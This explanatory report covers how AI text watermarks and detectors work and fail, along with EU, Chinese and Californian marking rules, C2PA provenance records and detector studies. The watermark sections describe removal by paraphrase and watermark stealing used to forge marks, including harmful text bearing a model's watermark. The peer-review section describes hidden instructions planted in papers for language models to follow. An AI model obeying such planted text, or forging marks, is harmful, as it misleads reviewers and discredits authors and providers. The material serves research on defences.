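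The two papers also differ on how often removal works in practice. On text by Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues lowered the green-list watermark's average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 preferred the original texts only slightly, by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Harel-Canada and colleagues removed watermarks in 26% of attempts on average, and in only about 10% once they excluded texts that human reviewers found worse than the original.

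That average makes watermarks look safer than they are because it covers 21 combinations of watermark and editing method, several of which almost never removed the watermark. A real attacker could choose a better one. The most successful combination removed the watermark 75% of the time, or about 49% after human review. It targeted a watermark whose green lists depend on the meaning of the preceding text, so that design doesn't guarantee protection. The researchers also counted a removal only if the score fell within two standard deviations of the average for unwatermarked text. With a threshold of four, they would have counted more.

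Harel-Canada and colleagues also doubt that small changes can connect every good text to every other. There may be no series of good stories that gradually turns *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*, because the versions in between would be incoherent. But an attacker only has to reach one good text without the watermark. If a request has only one good answer, an attacker can't change it without spoiling it, but the model can't watermark it either.

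Even if the proof holds in practice, it is about determined attackers. Zhang and colleagues accept that a watermark can still make cheating less convenient and help companies keep machine-written text out of their training data.

### Forged watermarks

The opposite attack is to put a model's watermark on text that the model didn't write. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) estimated enough of a watermark's secret rules to imitate it, using only the watermarked model's answers. Those answers would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. More than 80% of the forgeries met a minimum standard of quality and were identified as watermarked by a test with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The target was a later version of the green-list watermark that researchers had thought safe from forgery.

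The researchers could also add the watermark while paraphrasing an unwatermarked text, such as one by a human author, and succeeded at least 74% of the time. In another test, the watermarked model refused every harmful request, but they still produced harmful texts that carried its watermark. A forger could use such texts to damage the reputation of the company that runs the model.

Estimating the watermark's rules also makes it easier to remove, even from long texts, where an ordinary paraphrase usually fails. For texts of about 1,000 tokens, DIPPER alone almost never removed the watermark, but with the estimated rules it succeeded about 80% of the time.

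Designers can make the rules harder to learn by basing each green list on several previous tokens instead of one. But then changing one word can alter the lists for several tokens after it. Jovanović and colleagues tested a version that adds up information from three previous tokens. Their forgeries succeeded only 54 to 77% of the time, but DIPPER alone removed the watermark from 71 to 92% of long texts.

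Some forgeries don't require knowing the watermark's rules. A watermark that survives light editing also survives an edit that reverses a sentence's meaning or inserts an insult, and *DualGuard* (2025) points out that a detector will still attribute the altered text to the model. Making a watermark more resistant to paraphrase therefore makes this kind of forgery easier.

Forgery harms trust in the test's flags more than removal does. Suppose again that 1% of texts come from the watermarked model and that the test has the earlier error rates of 99.4% true positives and 6 in 100,000 false positives. If half of the model's users remove the watermark, the test misses more texts, but 98.8% of its flags are still correct. If nobody removes it but forgers add it to one in a thousand human-written texts, only about 90% of flags are correct. If they add it to one in a hundred, about 50% are correct.

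Removal mostly weakens a negative result, which was already weak evidence of a human author, but forgery undermines the positive result, which was the watermark's main advantage over other methods. Forgers can choose their victims, so a flag is especially doubtful when someone had a motive to discredit the author or the company. Once people know that forgery is possible, someone caught with machine-written text can also claim that the watermark was forged.

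Researchers have proposed several defences against forgery. In one test of *StealthInk* (2025), a watermark designed to be harder to forge, only 29% of forgeries passed, compared with about 70% and 98% for two other designs, even though forgeries of those two had to pass a stricter test. *DualGuard* uses two watermarks that agree in harmless text and diverge when someone turns it into harmful text. But attacks have also improved, and *RLSpoofer* (2026) forged another watermark 62% of the time after training on only 100 pairs of texts.

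## SynthID-Text: a watermark in everyday use

The green-list watermark started as a research design, and its bonus for green words slightly distorts a model's choices. Google DeepMind wanted a watermark it could use in a product without making the writing worse. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the result, SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic adopted a version of it for Claude in 2026. OpenAI had its own watermark ready by about 2023 but did not release it, and announced a different one in October 2026.

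### How the tournament works

Like the green-list method, SynthID-Text seeds a random number generator with a secret key and the preceding text, in this case the last four tokens. For each new position, the generator gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1. The software then draws two candidate tokens according to the model's usual probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks one of the two at random.

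The full method is a knockout tournament with several rounds, each with its own random scores. With three rounds, the software draws eight candidates and pairs them off. The first set of scores leaves four, the second leaves two, and the third decides the winner, which becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates per token, so the software instead calculates how each round changes the probabilities.

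To test a text, the detector uses the key to recover each published token's score in every round, then averages the scores. The average should be about 0.5 for unwatermarked text and higher for watermarked text. The detector doesn't need the losing candidates.

In a single round, if the two candidates are different tokens, at least one of them has a score of 1 in three of the four equally likely cases. The winner's expected score is therefore 3/4. If both draws are the same token, there is nothing to choose between, and the expected score is 1/2. If c is the probability of drawing the same token twice, then

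expected score = c × 1/2 + (1 − c) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

### Why predictable text carries little of the mark

When many words would fit, c might be 0.1, and the winner's expected score is 0.725. When one token has a probability of about 95%, c is about 0.9 and the expected score is 0.525, barely different from that of unwatermarked text.

The first score is 0.225 above chance and the second only 0.025, a ninth as much. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tokens, so the predictable text has to be 81 times as long to give equally strong evidence. With one round and a false positive rate of 1%, the average text would reach the threshold after about 27 tokens in the first case and 2,200 in the second. More rounds add evidence, but each one leaves less randomness in the choice of the next token, so later rounds add less.

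The green list has the same problem with "Obama" after "Barack", because there is no real choice of the next token. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), sums also leave no choice, and computer code leaves less than ordinary prose. A short factual answer to a homework question may therefore contain almost no watermark, even if a student copied it unchanged.

This problem could get worse as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next tokens, and that post-training on people's preferences can reduce variety further.

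### The effect on quality

A tournament with two candidates per match doesn't change a word's probability on average. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 60% and "grey" has 40%. The software draws "overcast" twice 36% of the time and one of each 48% of the time. Averaged over all possible random scores, "overcast" wins half of the mixed matches, so its total is 36% + 24% = 60%. The green-list bonus can change the average. Suppose one word has a probability of 90% and its only alternative has 10%. With half the vocabulary green and δ = 2, the bonus lowers the first word's average probability to about 83%.

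Using more than two candidates per match makes the watermark easier to detect but changes the model's average token probabilities. Google chose two. The software also leaves a token unmarked if the same four preceding tokens have already come up in the response, because repeating the same scores can push a model into loops. Even so, the watermark makes a model's different answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

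Google tested the watermark by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%. Both differences favoured the watermarked model, but neither was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, Gemma, one of Google's downloadable models, answered 3,000 questions with and without the watermark. Raters who compared the answers had no significant preference on correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities. The watermark slowed Gemma by 0.57%.

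This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't noticeably harm individual answers. It doesn't measure the loss of variety, because a user who sees only one answer can't tell how similar another would have been.

### Detection by length

Dathathri and colleagues found that longer texts were easier to detect, and that SynthID-Text outperformed the strongest earlier method that preserves quality, especially when the model's choices were predictable. Their detector can also leave uncertain texts unclassified, which keeps its error rates low on the rest.

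OpenAI's tests of textGrain, the watermark it announced in October 2026, give an idea of how much text detection needs. At a target false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI detected the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those of 400 tokens (roughly 300 words), according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but it gave no figures for the comparison.

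### Editing, translation and mixing

Small edits do more damage to SynthID-Text than to the original green list because each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it instead of one. A score survives only if all five tokens are unchanged. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% of the scores survive (0.9⁵), compared with 81% for the green list. If they replace 25%, about 24% survive, and the average text would have to be about 18 times as long to give equally strong evidence.

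OpenAI measured a similar decline for textGrain, according to the Chinese news article *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026). In 400-token texts, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms cut the detection rate from 92% to 66%, and replacing 25% cut it to 17%.

Independent tests of SynthID-Text give conflicting results on how much rewording it survives. In *SAMark* (2026), which proposes a rival watermark, detection at a 1% false positive rate fell from at least 99% to between 23% and 59%, depending on the model and the attack. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* found that paraphrase removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the test had detected it. It also cites an earlier experiment that detected 49.8% of watermarked texts after paraphrase and 23.2% after translation. In *Vaporizer* (2026), by contrast, rewording removed the mark from at most 14% of texts.

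The forensic test has the same weakness here as with the green list, since it detected only 20% of the watermarked texts before anyone changed them. It also wrongly flagged 5.4% of unwatermarked texts, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of only 3.7. In *SAMark*, the ratio before any attack was about 99. Both tests used the same published method, so the name "SynthID" on a detector doesn't guarantee a particular error rate.

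Such differences may come partly from the choice of detector. Google's researchers offer one that simply averages the scores and another that learns from sample texts. *TextSeal* (2026), which introduces another watermark, avoids the learning one because its results depend on the samples it learned from.

Surrounding human text dilutes SynthID-Text's watermark, as it does a green-list watermark. The detector in *TextSeal* therefore looks for watermarked passages as well as scoring the whole document.

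### The watermark that OpenAI held back

In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had debated a watermark for ChatGPT for about two years and that it had been ready for about a year. The report, quoted in Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), described the system as 99.9% effective. That figure is hard to interpret without a false positive rate or a length of text.

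OpenAI had commercial reasons to hesitate over watermarking. In a survey it commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, according to a report quoted by Willison (2024). But Search Engine Journal reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use the service less if it had a watermark.

OpenAI also gave technical reasons. It said the watermark worked well against local changes, including paraphrase, but poorly against translation or rewriting by another model, TechSpot reports. Because of this weakness, OpenAI called the watermark "trivial" to get around, according to The Decoder (2024).

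OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to improve their English. A watermark test may correctly find that a model chose many of the words, but a teacher or employer may then wrongly conclude that the model supplied the ideas. This harm doesn't come from the test's false positives, which are equally likely for all writers.

Anthropic's explanation of its watermark shows when this could happen. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words are still the writer's, and there may be too few changes for the watermark to be detected. If Claude translates the writer's text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) notes that press releases drafted by people could carry it too. Anthropic says the test can't distinguish a text that Claude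 wrote from one that it heavily edited.

OpenAI changed its position on text watermarking on October 5, 2026, after a European Union requirement to mark machine-written text took effect. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. The results for textGrain suggest that OpenAI hadn't solved the problem of rewording, so the law probably explains the change better than any technical advance. The commercial risk had also shrunk, since Google and Anthropic were marking text too.

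textGrain allows for some randomness even after the key and the preceding words are fixed. In a simplified example that its first author, Li Xiang, gave to 樊, a model is equally likely to describe the weather as warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but someone with the key can detect the preference. The designers set a limit on how much of the model's freedom the watermark may use, because a stronger preference is easier to detect but makes repeated answers more alike.

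### Who marks text and who can check it

In November 2025, Google was the only one of these three companies known to watermark text, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025). A year later, all three had announced a watermark, but outsiders had few ways to check text for one.

| Company | Text with a watermark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini's app and website | Approved journalists, media professionals and researchers (as of November 2025) |
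| Anthropic | Claude models launched since August 2, 2026, worldwide, with older ones to follow | Anthropic promised a testing service "soon" in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU, and other services only if the business customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Google opened a SynthID detector to the public worldwide on October 7, 2026, but Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, describes it as a tool for images and videos. Even people with access to a text detector may learn little from it. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) examined Gemini and found that it gave outsiders only a yes or no, without a score for the strength of the evidence.

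OpenAI says it is keeping its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". If one text in a hundred carried the watermark, only about 45% of flags would be correct at the rates OpenAI reported for 200-token passages. A stricter threshold would raise that share. The French company Mistral described its watermark in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on December 2, 2026, and reports detecting 91 to 95% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

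Each company has its own key, so someone who doesn't know which model to suspect has to run several tests. Five independent tests with a false positive rate of 1% each would wrongly flag about 4.9% of human texts. At Mistral's rate of 0.1%, they would wrongly flag about 0.5%.

### Text from models without a watermark

A watermark test can't detect text from a model whose developer doesn't add the watermark. SynthID-Text is free for other developers to download and use, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is hard to enforce on open models. People who run a model on their own computers control the software that picks each token, and the watermark is part of that software. OpenAI's business customers can also leave the watermark off.

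Suppose that one text in ten is machine-written, that half of the machine-written texts come from watermarked services, and that the tests detect 90% of the watermarked texts and wrongly flag 1% of all others. If the tests don't flag a text, the chance that a machine wrote it falls only from 10% to 5.8%. Tests that never missed a watermark would lower it to 5.3%, because the other half of the machine-written texts have no watermark.

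People who want to hide their use of a model also have a reason to choose one without a watermark. If only a tenth of the machine texts came from watermarked services, a text that passed the original tests would still have a 9.2% chance of being machine-written.

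## The European marking duty and signed records of origin

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the main reason OpenAI began to watermark ChatGPT's text in Europe. It requires AI companies to mark machine-written text so that software can recognise it, and some publishers to tell readers when a machine wrote a text. Both duties have large exceptions, so a text without a mark or label may still be entirely machine-written.

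### The duty to mark machine text

The marking duty applies to providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name. They must mark the system's output in a machine-readable form and give people a way to detect the mark. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), companies outside the EU have the same duty if people use the output in the EU, unless that use is incidental or unforeseeable. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

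Providers can choose their marking method, such as a watermark or a signed record attached to a file. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but only as far as current technology allows. "Robust" means that the mark should withstand deliberate attacks as well as ordinary changes. But the European Commission says providers don't have to use techniques that aren't yet available, so a watermark that heavy paraphrasing removes may still comply.

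The article exempts standard editing help and changes that don't substantially alter the user's text. The guidelines also exclude some kinds of output that are unlikely to deceive readers.

| Output | Must the provider mark it? |
|---|---|
| Article written from a prompt | Yes |
| Summary of a person's text | Yes |
| Rewrite that changes style, structure and meaning | Yes |
| Corrected grammar and minor polishing | No |
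| Translation | No |
| Computer code | No |
| Single word or image caption | No |

The exemption for translation is generous, because the model chooses every word of the translated text. Anthropic's watermark appears in translations anyway, so text can carry a mark even when the law doesn't require one. The duty also covers text that mixes human and machine writing, so a mark doesn't show that a machine wrote all of it.

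A company that releases only a downloadable model, without a complete AI system, doesn't have to mark the model's output, though the Commission encourages it to help with marking. Anyone who builds a chatbot on that model and offers it in the EU must mark the chatbot's output. A student who runs the model at home may therefore get unmarked text without anyone breaking the rule.

Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amendment gave providers until December 2 to mark the output of systems already on the market. The Council of the EU adopted the amendment on June 29, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). The extension has now ended, as the Polish magazine iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on December 2. Companies don't have to mark text generated before August 2, so nearly all the machine text online in early December 2026 was generated before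 the full duty applied.

Authorities can fine a company that breaks the rules up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000.

### What the code of practice asks for text

Independent experts wrote a code of practice with more specific instructions, published on June 10, 2026. Signing is voluntary and adds no legal duties, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission has approved the code as a way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

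About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the section for providers. The list doesn't include the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but they have the same legal duty if they offer their systems in the EU.

The code normally requires two layers of marking, such as signed metadata (information stored with a file) and a watermark. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), free-form text needs only one layer because it can't carry metadata. Companies must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The threshold is sensible because a watermark test has few tokens to count in a short text, but it leaves out many product reviews, emails and social media posts.

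Companies may also log their models' output, but they don't have to. According to the law firm PLMJ, logging is suitable for text under the code but insufficient on its own. Logs can help catch paraphrased text, but they reduce users' privacy, which is a good reason not to require them.

By February 2, 2027, companies must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try each one. They could, for example, use a common interface that passes a text to the right detector, or run a shared detector. False positives still add up if the shared system runs every company's test on every text.

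Freshfields also reports that detection must in principle be free, and that regulators, journalists and independent researchers must have unlimited access. The Commission's guidelines add that anyone who might encounter the text should be able to check it. OpenAI's restricted text detector does not seem to meet that standard.

### When publishers must tell readers

People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to disclose when AI has generated or altered text they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Readers must be able to see the disclosure without special software. Unlike providers, these users had no extension beyond August 2.

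The Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, health, consumer safety and science. A newspaper's machine-written summary of an article about a town council decision would need a label. A fantasy novel, an ordinary product description or a student's homework would not.

Publishers don't need to label machine-written text if a person has reviewed it and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including at least the facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is a review by another AI system. If a model makes substantive changes after the editor approves the text, the exception no longer applies.

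A newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by a model without telling its readers, as long as an editor checks it properly. This is reasonable if the main danger is unchecked facts. But it doesn't help readers who want to know whether a person wrote the article, perhaps because they value the author's own observations.

The exception is also hard to enforce. According to Freshfields, publishers who follow the code must identify who is responsible and document how they organise reviews, but they don't have to record each review. An authority investigating one article may have little evidence beyond the editor's word that someone reviewed it.

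### Chinese and Californian rules

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, rely more on visible labels. Chatbots and writing tools must add a visible notice to text that could mislead the public, and a hidden label to file metadata. Users can ask for a version without the visible notice, but they then become responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a log for at least six months. Online platforms must check files for the hidden label and warn readers if they find one. Under the AI Act, the EU only encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels.

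California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to mark images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool for them. A 2025 amendment set its starting date at August 2, 2026, the same day as Article 50. The marking and detection duties don't cover text.

### How a signed record works

Unlike a typical watermark, a signed provenance record can include the exact model and the date, whatever the length of the text.

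To make a signed record, software first calculates a hash, a fixed-length code that depends on every character in the text. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is 64 characters long. The table shows the first eight characters of the hash for three versions of the same sentence.

| Text | Start of its hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3 |
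| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

Changing a word or adding a full stop produces a completely different hash. The method is designed so that nobody can, in practice, find a second text with the same hash.

The software then puts the hash in a record with facts about the text's origin, such as "generated by this model on December 1, 2026". The company signs the record with a private key that only it holds, and either attaches the record to the text or stores it in a database. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but they can't use that key to sign a record.

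Later, a reader's software recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. If the two match and the signature is valid, the text hasn't changed since someone with the company's key signed the record.

If someone changes "dog" to "cog", the signature on the record is still valid, but the text no longer matches the hash in the record. The reader can tell that the text changed after the company signed it, but not who changed it or how much of it came from a model. If someone copies only the words into an email, the reader has no record to check.

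A watermark would survive copying, but it gives only statistical evidence. A matching hash and a valid signature show almost conclusively which text the company signed, but they don't show whether the facts in the record are true.

### Hiding a record in plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a widely used standard for such records. This standard is the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media. C2PA's *Content Credentials* uses the term "assertion" for each statement about a file. Software combines the assertions into a claim and signs it. The assertions, claim and signature together form a manifest.

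Software can put a manifest in a web page without displaying it, but plain text, such as a chat message, has only characters. C2PA therefore writes the manifest in characters that readers can't see, as *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes 256 "variation selectors", which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. A byte of data also has 256 possible values, so each selector can represent one byte.

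These characters should survive copying and pasting, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, so a person who copies a whole message may also copy its record. The record disappears if someone retypes the message or a program removes unusual characters. If someone copies only one paragraph of a longer text, the record no longer matches, even if it is copied too, because the hash covers the whole text.

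The method can also make short texts much longer. A 3,000-byte manifest would add 3,000 invisible characters to a 100-word message of about 600 characters.

In a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley object that C2PA uses the selectors in a way the standard doesn't allow. Unicode's experts had already rejected a similar idea, partly because invisible characters can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley acknowledge that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems. They also report that Microsoft planned to argue that Article 50 shouldn't apply to plain text. The final code does cover plain text, but allows a watermark without signed metadata.

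Another option is to store the manifest separately, which C2PA suggests for formats that can't contain one. The reader's software then has to find the right manifest. If it searches by hash, changing even one word of the text makes the search fail.

Signed metadata can also compromise privacy by revealing who used a model. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected that the code's second draft mentioned privacy for watermarks and logs but not for signed metadata, and argued that EU data protection law wasn't enough of a safeguard. The Commission's later guidelines say companies shouldn't process information about a text's creator for this purpose.

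### Drafts and keystroke histories

A writer can also document that a person wrote the text. Word processors such as Google Docs keep earlier versions of a document, and some writing tools record each keystroke and paste. A teacher can use these records to see how an essay developed from a rough outline, including which sentences the writer moved, deleted or rewrote.

A history like this is useful because a writer who pasted in a finished essay would be unlikely to have one. Retyping a chatbot's answer also tends to look different from composing. At 40 words a minute, a person can retype a 1,000-word essay in 25 minutes, working from the first sentence to the last with few changes. Someone composing the same essay will usually take much longer and revise more.

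But the log only records how the words got into the document, so it can't show whether the writer thought of them or read them on a phone. People can fake revisions, and a program can produce keystrokes. A student who gets an outline from a chatbot and then writes every sentence will leave a genuine history, even if the teacher forbade the outline.

Logs can also make honest people look guilty. A student may write by hand and type up the final draft, or write in one program and paste the text into another. Dictation software can enter whole sentences at once, which is a particular problem for people who can't type easily. Someone who didn't know to keep a log can't create one after being accused.

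Keystroke logs are also far more intrusive than the finished text. They can show when a person works, how long they hesitate and what they delete. A journalist might delete a confidential source's name from an article, but the log would still contain it. Typing rhythms differ between people, so a log without a name on it may still identify the writer.

Writers can limit what they reveal by keeping the log on their own computer and showing it only if someone challenges them. They can also have a trusted service sign and date the hash of each draft, without giving the service the draft. C2PA describes a similar use of time-stamps as "proof of existence". A time-stamp only proves that a draft existed by that date. One from 2021 would be excellent evidence that ChatGPT didn't write the text, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet, but a model could have written a draft stamped last week.

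### Honest authors and dishonest ones

An honest student can offer drafts and a log, which may settle a dispute that a detector's score could not. These records help much less against a dishonest writer, who can decline to provide them. Provider marks work better in that case because they don't depend on the writer's cooperation. They should catch many people who paste in a chatbot's answer without thinking, but not those who choose an unmarked model or rewrite the text thoroughly.

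In both cases, a missing record is much weaker evidence of machine writing than it may seem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students hand in machine-written essays. Suppose also that 810 of the 900 honest students can show a convincing writing history, and that 20 of the 100 dishonest students fake one. A convincing history lowers the chance that a machine wrote the essay from 10% to 2.4%. The chance rises to 47% for the 170 students without one, 90 of whom are honest.

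If 99% of honest students could show a convincing history, only nine of them would lack one, and about 90% of the essays without a history would be machine-written. A missing history would then be strong evidence of machine writing. But the school would first have to persuade almost every honest student to record how they write, and the nine who couldn't or wouldn't would look guiltier than before.

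## Newspapers, book reviews and prizes: effects on reading and trust

In the summer of 2025, American newspapers published thousands of articles that a detector attributed at least partly to a machine, and they rarely told their readers. In 2026, the organizers of two literary prizes investigated winners after a detector flagged their stories, and both let the awards stand. Unnoticed machine text and false suspicion of human authors are both harmful, and stricter detection usually reduces the first but increases the second.

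### Machine text in American newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. They ran them through a detector made by Pangram, which employs some of the researchers. It labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine writing, for a total of 9.1%.

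Small papers used AI far more than large ones. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% in larger papers. It also flagged 31% of the articles in languages other than English, most of them in Spanish. Machine translation probably doesn't explain the high rate, because the detector's scores usually fell when the researchers translated English articles with a language model.

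The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven articles disclosed the use of AI, and 186 of the newspapers had no public policy on it.

To estimate the false positive rate, Russell and colleagues used 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody could have used ChatGPT. Pangram flagged five of them, or 0.1%. If it made errors at the same rate in the newspaper sample, about 170 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles were written entirely by people.

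Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct a total for them:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Correcting for a false positive rate of 0.1% and a true positive rate of 97% raises the newspaper share from 9.1% to 9.3%. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, it would be 8.4%. The estimate is therefore fairly reliable, as long as the detector does about as well on real newspaper articles as in tests.

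This correction doesn't show which 170 articles the detector got wrong, so it doesn't help the journalists who wrote them. A single flag is also less reliable where machine text is rare. Pangram flagged 0.7% of articles in the news pages of the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about one in seven of those flags would be wrong, compared with one in a hundred in the full sample.

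### Half of new online articles

The share of machine-written articles seems much higher on the open web. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* examined 55,400 English articles published between January 2020 and March 2026, drawn at random from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors and counted an article as machine-written if most of it seemed to be. The share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

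The detectors wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of the articles from before ChatGPT. They missed 2% or less of the articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Correcting for these errors lowers the latest estimate from 49.9% to 49.6%.

The true miss rate could be higher, because Graphite tested the detectors on articles written from one plain prompt. Real publishers may edit the text or ask for a particular style, and Epoch AI found that detectors missed 10 to 18% of texts in which a model imitated an author. If detectors missed 15% of the machine-written articles on the web, the true share of machine-written articles would be about 58%.

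The estimate also depends on what counts as an article. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled web pages of every kind from the same archive for the Pew Research Center. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. The share was 35% among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release.

These results are compatible with Graphite's. Pew's 35% includes pages from 2023, when fewer people used language models, and pages that aren't articles. Only 10 to 15% of pages have a date that software can read, so the dated pages may not be typical. Neither figure measures what people read, and Graphite says machine-written articles largely don't appear in Google's search results or in ChatGPT.

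Pew also ran 62,370 pages through two detectors, both made by Pangram, and they agreed on 96% of them. Agreement was high partly because most pages were human-written and easy to agree on. Pew also reports a kappa of 0.61, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance. If both detectors flagged about the same number of pages, these figures imply that when one flagged a page, the other did so only about 63% of the time. Their totals were still close because the number of pages flagged only by the first detector was roughly the same as the number flagged only by the second.

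Estimates of the share of machine-written text become unreliable when the true share is close to the detector's false positive rate. In early 2026, Pew's detector flagged 1.0% of pages on .edu sites, which are mostly those of American universities. It also flagged 0.3% to 0.6% of .edu pages from before ChatGPT existed, so perhaps half of the 1.0% is error. On .com sites the share rose from 1.1% to 9.4%, far too large an increase for false positives to explain.

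### Peer reviews

Scientists who review each other's papers are supposed to give their own judgment, so many conferences limit how reviewers use language models. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, tried two rules in 2026. Some reviewers could not use a model at all, while others could use one to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports three measures of how many reviewers broke the complete ban.

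| Method | Share found | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in the papers | 1.5% of reviews | Reviews containing phrases that only a model would have added |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | Reviewers who admitted using a model |
| Pangram | 47.8% of reviews | Reviews labelled AI-generated or mixed |

For the first method, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in its review. They chose the phrases at random from about 170,000, so the chance of any false positive among 53,000 reviews was about 1 in 10,000. But they could only catch people with this method if those people gave the whole file to a model and kept the phrases in its answer. The survey left out the people caught this way, and others may not have wanted to admit breaking the rule.

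Pangram's figure comes from a sample, so the true share of flagged reviews could be between about 42% and 54%. False positives are unlikely to explain most of the flags. If only half of the flagged reviews involved AI, Pangram would have wrongly flagged nearly a third of the human-written reviews. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) found that Pangram flagged none of the human reviews from 2017 or earlier, although some of them may have been in its training data.

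Interpreting a flag is harder, because detectors also flag some reviews that a person wrote and a language model only polished. Saha and colleagues had language models polish the old reviews without changing their content, which many conferences allow. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews as AI-generated, and GPTZero 3.4%. At these rates, a conference the size of NeurIPS, with more than 75,000 reviews, could wrongly accuse over 2,000 people if everyone polished their reviews.

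Saha and colleagues therefore doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that 21% of reviews for another conference, ICLR 2026, were fully AI-generated. But polishing alone explains little of that figure. Even if all the remaining reviewers had polished their text with AI, correcting for the 3.1% error rate would lower the estimate only to about 19%. Reviewers who gave a model their main points and asked it to write the review could account for more, because the model wrote nearly all the words even though the judgment was theirs.

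Other detectors flag polished text much more often. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a detector called MELD, which flagged 39.5% of polished reviews but at most 0.4% of those written before 2023. The number of reviews MELD flags is therefore reasonable evidence of how many a model wrote or polished, but poor evidence of how many it wrote outright. Gusev warns against using such labels to act against an individual reviewer.

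### Non-native writers and students

Early detectors were particularly unfair to people writing in a second language. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports a test of seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of these essays as machine-written, but rarely flagged essays by American eighth-graders.

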